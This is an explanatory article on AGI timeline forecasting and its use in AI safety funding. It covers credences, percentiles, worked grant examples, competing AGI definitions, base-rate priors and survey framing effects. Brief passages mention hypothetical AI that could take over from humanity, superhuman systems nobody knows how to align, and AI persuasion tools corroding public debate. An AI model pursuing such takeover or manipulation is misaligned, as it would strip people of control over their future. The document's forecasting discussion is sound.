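# AGI timeline estimates and their use in AI safety strategy

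## What a timeline estimate is and what it is used for

In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, a timeline estimate is a judgement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI about as capable as skilled people across most cognitive work, though forecasters set the exact threshold differently. Informed people disagree about the date by decades, so they usually give an estimate as a probability, such as a 30% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029. A person's timeline distribution is the full set of probabilities they assign to each possible arrival date and to AGI never arriving.

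People estimate timelines because they must commit money and working years before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was building a team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" referred to timelines. A funder's timeline estimate affects which grants it makes and how fast it spends, since money left unspent when AGI arrives may come too late to help.

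A research organisation has to decide how long it can wait for results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the inner workings of neural networks moved away from a long-term programme to understand them fully. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey bases the change on present safety needs rather than an AGI date, but an estimated date would also be relevant to the decision. A student choosing between a doctorate and a job faces a similar decision.

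Governments have to prepare too. A US law enacted in December 2025 sets up a committee under the Secretary of Defense that must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Lawfare reports that the committee's duties include forecasting AI development and planning for systems such as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted under human direction, points out that strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to job losses only if it arrives later.

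### Probability for something that happens once

An AGI timeline estimate such as "30% by the end of 2029" is a credence, a personal degree of belief. It isn't based on a frequency, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents is, because AGI will arrive for the first time at most once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the classic way to measure a credence, which comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 and nothing otherwise, a person whose credence is 30% regards 30 cents as the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

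One known weakness of the betting definition is that the event may change what the winnings are worth. The encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who bet, at the time of the 1999 solar eclipse, that the world would end. If he had been right, he would have won a million pounds but been unable to spend it. This weakness matters a good deal for AGI, which might make a dollar far more or far less useful to its owner, so the price at which people trade such tickets might not reflect what they believe. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair, without an actual bet, and to measure the prize by its value to that person instead of in dollars.

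Credences also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 35% chance of arriving in 2030–2036, but says 55% when asked about arrival by the end of 2036. A bettor could buy a ticket from this person for 55 cents that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and sell them $1 tickets on the two shorter periods for 30 and 35 cents. The payouts cancel whenever AGI arrives, or if it never does, so the bettor keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and some use it to argue that rational credences must obey the rules of probability. Given the first two answers, the third should have been 65%.

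Obeying the rules of probability does not make a credence sensible. Someone could put 99% on AGI arriving next Tuesday and remain consistent by spreading 1% over everything else. Better credences differ from worse ones in their evidence and, where events allow it, in a record of predictions that people can check. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter shows how a probability can be personal by flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking a listener for "your" probability of heads. Nothing random remains, yet the listener still reasonably says 50%, because the number describes the listener's ignorance. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, reads de Finetti's slogan as denying only that probability is an objective property of the world.

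One reason to use numbers for something so uncertain is that words convey probabilities less clearly. Spiegelhalter writes that in 1961 US military assessors gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance". The invasion failed badly. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, adds that people can give a probability without claiming expertise. We should give heads a 50% probability for both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, though we know much more about the first. Readers therefore have to ask separately how much thought went into a number.

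In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, rather than estimates of when AGI will arrive. They argue that there are no similar past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, which leaves "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the top quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the bottom quarter of expert forecasters put it close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

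Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to arrival dates, since AGI has no close precedent and nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Their point that scoring cannot expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million applies less well, because credences about AGI within a decade or two are mostly well above zero. They also limit their objection to public policy, where a state must justify its actions to people who disagree, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Philanthropists and students are private decision makers too, and they will act on some view of the date whether or not they write it down.

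### One distribution and the numbers people take from it

A hypothetical funder has $100 million to spend on AI safety at the start of 2027. It gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 35% chance of arriving in 2030–2036, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. It spreads the probability evenly within each of the first two periods, which gives 10 percentage points a year through 2029 and 5 a year from 2030 to 2036. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not a forecast.

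| Year | Chance AGI arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by year's end | Chance it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2028 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 2030 | 5% | 35% | 65% |
| 2031 | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2032 | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | 5% | 55% | 45% |
| 2035 | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 2036 | 5% | 65% | 35% |

The third column shows the cumulative probability, the running total of the yearly chances, which reaches 40% by the end of 2031. The last column shows the survival probability, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. It equals 100% minus the cumulative probability, so it is 60% at the end of 2031. Survival probability matters for any project that is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives.

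A percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. The funder's 10th percentile is the end of 2027, and the 40th is the end of 2031. The median is the 50th percentile, the end of 2033. The 90th percentile is after 2036, or does not exist if the funder gives "never" a probability of more than 10%.

The mode is the single most likely year. Here 2027, 2028 and 2029 tie for it at 10% each. The funder can therefore give a most likely year in the 2020s and a median of 2033 without contradicting itself.

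The expected value of a decision is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a grant funds work that will finish at the end of 2031, and the grant does 10 units of good if the work finishes before AGI arrives and none otherwise. If there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives after the work finishes, the expected value is 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 = 6 units.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, explains that the same kind of average fails for arrival dates because it is infinite or undefined if "never" has any probability at all. Averaging over only the cases in which AGI does arrive gives a conditional mean, which can also mislead. The funder's average over arrivals up to the end of 2036 falls in early 2031, well before the median, because it leaves out the 35% of probability that lies beyond 2036. According to the post,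 most people who say "two years" probably mean a median, but it is worth asking them.

### What a single date leaves out

Real timeline distributions tend to rise steeply early and have a long tail, so no single date describes them well. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the probability curve published by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the probability is 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later terms. Ord argues that a planner who treated arrival in the next term as settled, because it is the most likely,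 would have no hedge against early arrival and no way to benefit from a late one.

Single dates are also easily misunderstood. Many people heard of *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year, although by the time of writing its authors meant it as an early illustrative case. Ord expects some of these people to consider the whole worry refuted if 2027 passes uneventfully.

Two situations can have the same computed date for runaway AI progress and still call for quite different preparations, because a single date doesn't show how widely the possible outcomes are spread. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI progress that speeds itself up until it runs away. With one set of illustrative inputs, which are not estimates of the real world, a smooth version of the model puts the runaway point at 16.65 months. When progress instead comes as separate ideas arriving at random, the possible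 dates cluster tightly around that figure if the ideas are many and small. If the ideas are few and large, the dates spread widely, with a long late tail and a 14–20% chance of runaway within the first year.

To see how that changes a decision, suppose the invented funder must choose between two grants of equal cost. One finishes by the end of 2027 and does 10 units of good, and the other finishes by the end of 2031 and does 14. Either grant is worthless if AGI arrives before it finishes. Suppose also that a second invented funder has the same median date but a much narrower distribution, with a 25% chance of AGI in each year from 2032 to 2035 and no chance in any other year.

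| | Quick grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Funder with $100 million, broad distribution | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.60 × 14 = 8.4 |
| Second funder, narrow distribution | 1.00 × 10 = 10.0 | 1.00 × 14 = 14.0 |

The first funder should make the quick grant and the second should make the slow one, even though both would give "the end of 2033" as their timeline. If the first funder had planned around that date alone, it would have concluded that both grants would finish in time and picked the slow one, which has a lower expected value for that funder.

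Under a broad distribution, some slow projects lose to quicker ones, but others remain well ahead of the alternatives. The margin in the example is thin, and a slow grant worth 16 units would have won, with an expected value of 9.6. Ord makes the same calculation about writing a book, which takes roughly five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, arriving within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. Under the invented funder's distribution, it would keep 60%.

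### Two questions

Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast as one input to a decision, alongside the decision maker's values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably act differently. The grant example does not show this because it assumes that a piece of work does the same good whether AGI arrives one year or twenty years after it is completed.

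Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, divides the problem in two, and observes that the first part has had far more attention than the second:

1. How likely is each arrival date?
2. How much can be done if that date is the true one?

The arrival date someone plans around can differ from their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Delaney accepts a broad distribution but tentatively suggests planning around its 30th percentile, because the reasons for expecting more influence if AGI arrives early seem a bit stronger. For the invented funder, that would mean planning around the end of 2029 instead of the end of 2033. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, *broad timelines*, one commenter agrees that the distribution should be wide but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival.

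How much good a dollar does in each period can easily matter more than how likely AGI is to arrive in that period. The invented funder puts the chance of arrival at 30% by the end of 2029 and 35% in 2030–2036. Suppose a dollar aimed at the earlier period would do twice as much good, if AGI arrived then, as a dollar aimed at the later period would do if AGI arrived in that one. The next dollar would then be better spent on the earlier period, by 60 (30 × 2) to 35.

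## Choosing the event and the deadline

The hypothetical funder gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, but this figure has no clear meaning until the funder defines AGI. Forecasters who use that term or a similar one can mean quite different events, and some of their dates differ by decades largely for that reason. The funder also has to decide what it wants the date for. If it wants to know how long its grants can still make a difference, the relevant deadline may fall before AGI arrives or some years after.

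### What the main forecasts are about

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 shows how much the wording can matter. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

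The two definitions don't obviously justify a gap of 69 years. An occupation seems to be either one complex task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which was also more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. It may arise partly because only the question on high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also had to estimate when four particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, would be automated before they estimated when all jobs would be, and thinking through real jobs may have pushed their answers later. Some may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

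Forecast definitions are easy to confuse. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, but the survey question excluded deployment. They also use "high-level machine intelligence" both in the survey's sense and in an older, much weaker sense, which is AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Anyone comparing two forecasts therefore needs the full wording of each.

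The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert's forecast is 2050, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

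The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has mostly forecast narrower events. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "automated coder", which arrives when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

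Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform. Legg's "full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

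In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord forecasts transformative AI, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

| Event | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost | Must it be on sale or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | No |
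| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| LEAP panel's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times the cost of human labour | Yes, on sale |
| Automated coder | Software engineering, well enough that a company would sooner lose its human engineers | None stated, though cost would affect the company's choice | No, one company having it is enough |
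| Ord's transformative AI | Take over from humanity, or cause changes of similar size | None stated | For some of the examples |
| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | None stated | No |

The capabilities these definitions require differ in how much of human work they cover and whose performance AI has to match. Minimal AGI covers a broad range of work but requires only ordinary competence, while an automated coder could be very bad at everything except software.

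A cost limit in an event's definition can delay the event even when the capability exists. An AI that did all office work very well at ten times a person's wages could meet Legg's definition but would fail the LEAP panel's. At three times a person's wages, it could satisfy the panel's definition but would still not be high-level machine intelligence. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* must meet a speed condition as well, doing the best human coder's job faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

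Sarma and colleagues separate three stages in the deployment of a capability: it first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people then use it widely; and finally it has measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. One expert who predicts AGI by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

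Nobody knows how long the stages will take. Productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten.

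### Vague thresholds and uneven capabilities

Even a careful definition leaves borderline cases, and some commentators conclude that terms such as AGI are useless. Ord disagrees, and compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on the mountain above them. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered the cloud. They were still right to bring a rope for the poor visibility and a camera for the view from above. The idea of being inside the cloud helped them plan before the climb, and became less useful as they neared its edge.

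The reply is convincing for someone planning a decade ahead. It is less useful to the invented funder, who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, because two reasonable people might look back on that year and disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Ord thinks the question is already getting "a bit misty", and mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that current AI qualifies as AGI.

People can also change a definition without announcing it. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes an earlier post in which Legg described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus complained that this was an easier target than the one he and Legg had discussed in public the year before.

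For dates within the next few years, it therefore helps to define the event precisely enough that someone could later check whether it happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to do this for a prediction by Anthropic by restating "powerful AI" in more precise terms. A forecaster can also name a judge in advance, as in the LEAP question, where a majority of the panel decides.

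Sarma and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that there may be no threshold to forecast. AI capabilities are uneven, so a system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning. If they stay uneven, there is no single scale from today's AI to AGI, and no agreed way to add up strengths and weaknesses. They answer that "all tasks at human expert level" is still a coherent target, which AI has not reached until it falls short at nothing. They concede that progress towards it is hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be nearly there or very far away, depending on what the other 20% contains.

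This answer defends the definition but doesn't necessarily make it useful for planning. AI that still has a few odd weaknesses could transform the economy or become dangerous long before AI masters the last and hardest task. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. They recommend stating exactly what a forecast is about and tracking several capabilities separately.

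The hypothetical funder defines AGI by capability alone, as the first AI about as capable as skilled people across most cognitive work, whether or not the company that built it has put it on sale. An AI can meet this definition even if it is still worse than skilled people at some tasks.

### The point of no return

A funder that wants to reduce the risks from AI cares about when AGI arrives mainly because its own influence may end around then. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the funder should instead plan around what he calls the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer significantly reduce it.

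He gives three examples in which that day comes before any AI holds political power:

- A company has a superhuman AI that it still keeps confined. Nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the aims its developers intend, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety methods. They earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.
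- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. The people working on safety may have lost their own judgement too.

The last example requires very little of AI except skill at persuasion, so it could happen well before AGI on any of the definitions above. Kokotajlo offers these examples as possibilities, not forecasts. He adds that influence might fade over several years instead of ending on one day, and that it may already be fading.

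The deadline also depends on who is acting and what they can do. A minister who can order a data centre to shut down may still be able to influence the outcome when it is too late for a researcher whose next paper will take a year.

Influence can also outlast the arrival of AGI. This is more likely if the definition is undemanding, as with minimal AGI, which Legg expects to precede full AGI by years. A slow takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would also help by leaving time for new laws and research after AGI arrived. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects a decade or more between AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that far exceeds people in nearly everything. Another camp expects automated research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company and out of public view. That might leave almost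 no time for new laws or research.

Suppose the invented funder expects its influence to end one year before AGI arrives. The chance that its window closes by the end of 2029 is then the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, which the funder puts at 35%, not 30%. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would mean the funder's influence ended in 2026, before it made its first grant at the start of 2027.

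The timing can change which of the funder's two grants is better, because each now has to finish before the funder's influence ends. The quick grant finishes at the end of 2027 and the slow one at the end of 2031.

| When influence ends | Chance the window has closed by the end of 2029 | Quick grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before AGI arrives | 35% | 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.55 × 14 = 7.7 |
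| When AGI arrives | 30% | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.60 × 14 = 8.4 |
| Three years after AGI arrives | 0% | 1.00 × 10 = 10.0 | 0.80 × 14 = 11.2 |

With three more years of influence, the slow grant is worth more than the quick one, even though the funder's estimate of when AGI will arrive is unchanged. If the funder gives equal weight to the top and bottom rows, the quick grant is worth 9.0 units and the slow one 9.45. This average is valid only if the length of the window does not depend on the arrival date. A funder who thinks early arrival would bring a faster takeoff should use a shorter window after arrival for the early years.

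### Matching the event to the decision

Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 war games about AGI recommended very different policies depending on how they defined it and how much warning they expected. A funder can reduce this kind of confusion by starting from the decision and working back to the event:

1. Write down what the work is supposed to change, and who would have to change it.
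2. Name the development after which that change would be impossible or pointless.
3. Find the forecast whose event is closest to that development, and check its wording on capability, cost and deployment, along with any conditions attached to it.
4. Estimate the time between the forecast event and the real deadline, and move the whole distribution earlier or later by that amount.

A lab-policy grant might pay a small team to persuade AI companies to adopt rules on how they use their own models for research. Managers will find such rules much harder to accept once AI does most of a company's research, so the events that best match the grant's deadline are the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The LEAP panel's AGI would be a poor guide, because a company could use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. Sarma and colleagues likewise want security measures to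 depend on a model's capabilities rather than its deployment, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.

The rules would have to be in force before either event, so the funder should shift the distribution to earlier dates. The time left to put them in force may already be shrinking. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

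The right event for a training programme depends on what its graduates will do. If they will do technical safety research, their work loses most of its value when AI can do that research better and more cheaply. The superhuman AI researcher is therefore again a reasonable match. The automated coder is a poor match, since a researcher with good ideas might achieve more once AI can write all the code.

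If the graduates are going to advise governments, they may be useful for years after AGI exists, while officials decide where to allow it and how to deal with lost jobs. Their deadline therefore depends more on when AI is deployed than on when AGI arrives. Alexander estimates a 75% chance that at least three years will pass between AI being able to do most knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. But starting the graduates' training only when the effects appear would be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to set up retraining and benefit systems, even if they wait for evidence of job losses before using them.

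A campaign for a treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI would change the date of AGI if it succeeded. To find out how long it has, the campaign therefore needs a forecast of what will happen without a treaty. Its deadline is the point at which a halt would no longer help, perhaps because a company already has an AI that can improve itself with little human involvement, or because someone has stolen the means to build one.

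Forecasts differ in whether they allow for government intervention. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that their forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously been unclear about whether they allowed for government intervention, and some of them had explicitly assumed none.

If the invented funder's 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 also assumes no treaty, the campaign can use it unchanged. Suppose the funder also sees a 20% chance, however fast the technology moves, of a treaty that would keep AGI from arriving before 2030. Its overall estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is then 0.80 × 30% = 24%. The training programme should plan with 24%, because it has to allow for the possibility of a treaty. If the campaign used 24%, it would be treating its own possible success as a reason to hurry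 less.

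## Drawing up your own probability distribution

The hypothetical funder's figures, 30% by the end of 2029 and 65% by the end of 2036, have so far been given without explanation. To arrive at such figures, a forecaster can start from a base rate, build a view from the causes of AI progress, mix the resulting models, read off the percentiles and check them for contradictions. The result is an independent impression, meaning what the forecaster believes before giving weight to anyone else's forecast.

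### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. AGI has never arrived, so counting past successes would always give it a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse problem of how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

Applied to AGI, Laplace's method treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and starts by assuming that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that another failure follows *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance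 of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives a simpler way to remember this, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the fraction of trials that succeeded.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) counts 64 years without AGI from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting point for AI research, to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

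Davidson thinks this is too high. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year probability rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

Davidson's "semi-informative priors" keep Laplace's structure but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

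- **Start date:** when serious attempts began, so that earlier years do not count as failures.
- **Trial:** a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put in, or a 1% increase in the most compute (computing power) anyone has used to develop an AI system.
- **First-trial probability:** the chance of success at the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at one half.
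- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes on the record at the start, which controls how quickly real failures lower the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). In Epoch AI's example, the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 100 failures follow. The estimate then falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

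The first-trial probability affects the answer most. Davidson chooses it by looking at how long comparable achievements took, including 11 ambitious goals of scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years. He settles on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak. Treating each calendar year from 1956 as a trial, and assuming one virtual success, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 failed trials have little effect, lowering the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

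Other kinds of trial give higher probabilities: 8% if trials are measured by researchers' work and 15% if they are measured by compute. Both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and arrives at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give probabilities from 1% to 18%.

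By the start of 2027, when the invented funder makes its estimate, 70 years of AI research have failed to produce AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 12% by the end of 2036. Davidson's central calendar-year inputs give 0.8% and 2.6% for the same dates. The funder's estimates are 30% and 65%, so nearly all of the difference must come from evidence the base rate ignores, above all how close AI already is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson expected this omission to make the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission now probably makes them too low.

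### Building a view from causes

A forecaster who takes a causal view considers what makes AI better and how long that can continue. The obvious place to start is compute, by estimating how much AGI would need and when a company will be able to afford it. The amount needed is very hard to estimate. Davidson's yardsticks include all the computation in a human brain up to the age of 30, about 10²⁴ operations, and all the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so GPT-4 used twenty times the brain's figure without being AGI.

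Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Forecasters often combine the two trends into "effective compute", which is actual compute adjusted for better algorithms.

AI can also speed up its own development by doing some of the research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a model of this simple enough to work out by hand. It forecasts the automated coder from three of Kokotajlo's estimates:

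1. AI currently makes software engineers at AI companies 2 times as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. The gain doubles every 5 months.
3. The automated coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.

Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the starting figure is uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers an underestimate. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4 times. With the same doubling time, starting from a speedup of 1.2 times gives 33 months, and starting from 4 times gives 13. These estimates are for the automated coder, so a forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to add the time between the two.

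Obstacles are the easiest part to leave out, because a forecaster may not know what they are. Lifland, who co-wrote the update, expects a shortage of suitable training data to slow progress a little. Halstead, the third co-author, suggests that AI's judgement and its willingness to do what people want may improve more slowly than its technical skill. Halstead also thought the probabilities from the group's full model for an automated coder were too high, and lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

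Experience supports allowing for unknown mistakes in a model. The group's previous model put a similar milestone at December 2028. Lifland moved the date to 2030 solely to allow for such mistakes, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

### Turning a view into numbers

Timeline questions commonly take one of two forms. A fixed-year question asks how likely AGI is by a given date, such as "What is the chance of AGI by 2030?" A fixed-probability question asks when AGI reaches a given likelihood, such as "By what year is AGI 50% likely?" A consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution either way, but in practice people's answers to the two forms can imply very different distributions.

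In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers to fixed-probability or fixed-year questions about high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of it within 17 years for the 875 people with fixed-probability questions, and within 34 years for the 837 with fixed-year questions. Fixed-year questions had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

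The gap does not come from the statistics used to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists what the respondents typed:

| Format | Median answers on high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years, 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed year | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

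Researchers gave the same 20-year period a 50% chance in one format and a 30% chance in the other. Nobody has established why. Asking for a year may suggest that the event is bound to happen, and listing 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that those are the reasonable dates to consider.

The effect does not appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when AI would have experiences of its own. The median date did not differ significantly between the formats. They still warn that their fixed-probability answers may be too early, because respondents could not choose "never".

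A forecaster working alone should answer both kinds of question, preferably on different days, and investigate any disagreement between the answers before settling on a number. Fixed-year answers are usually more useful for making decisions. A funder, for example, wants to know the chance that AGI will arrive before a grant's set end date.

Research on judgement has also found that people tend to be overconfident, so the true answer falls outside the ranges they give much more often than they expect. Another problem is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number you see, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who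 saw 65.

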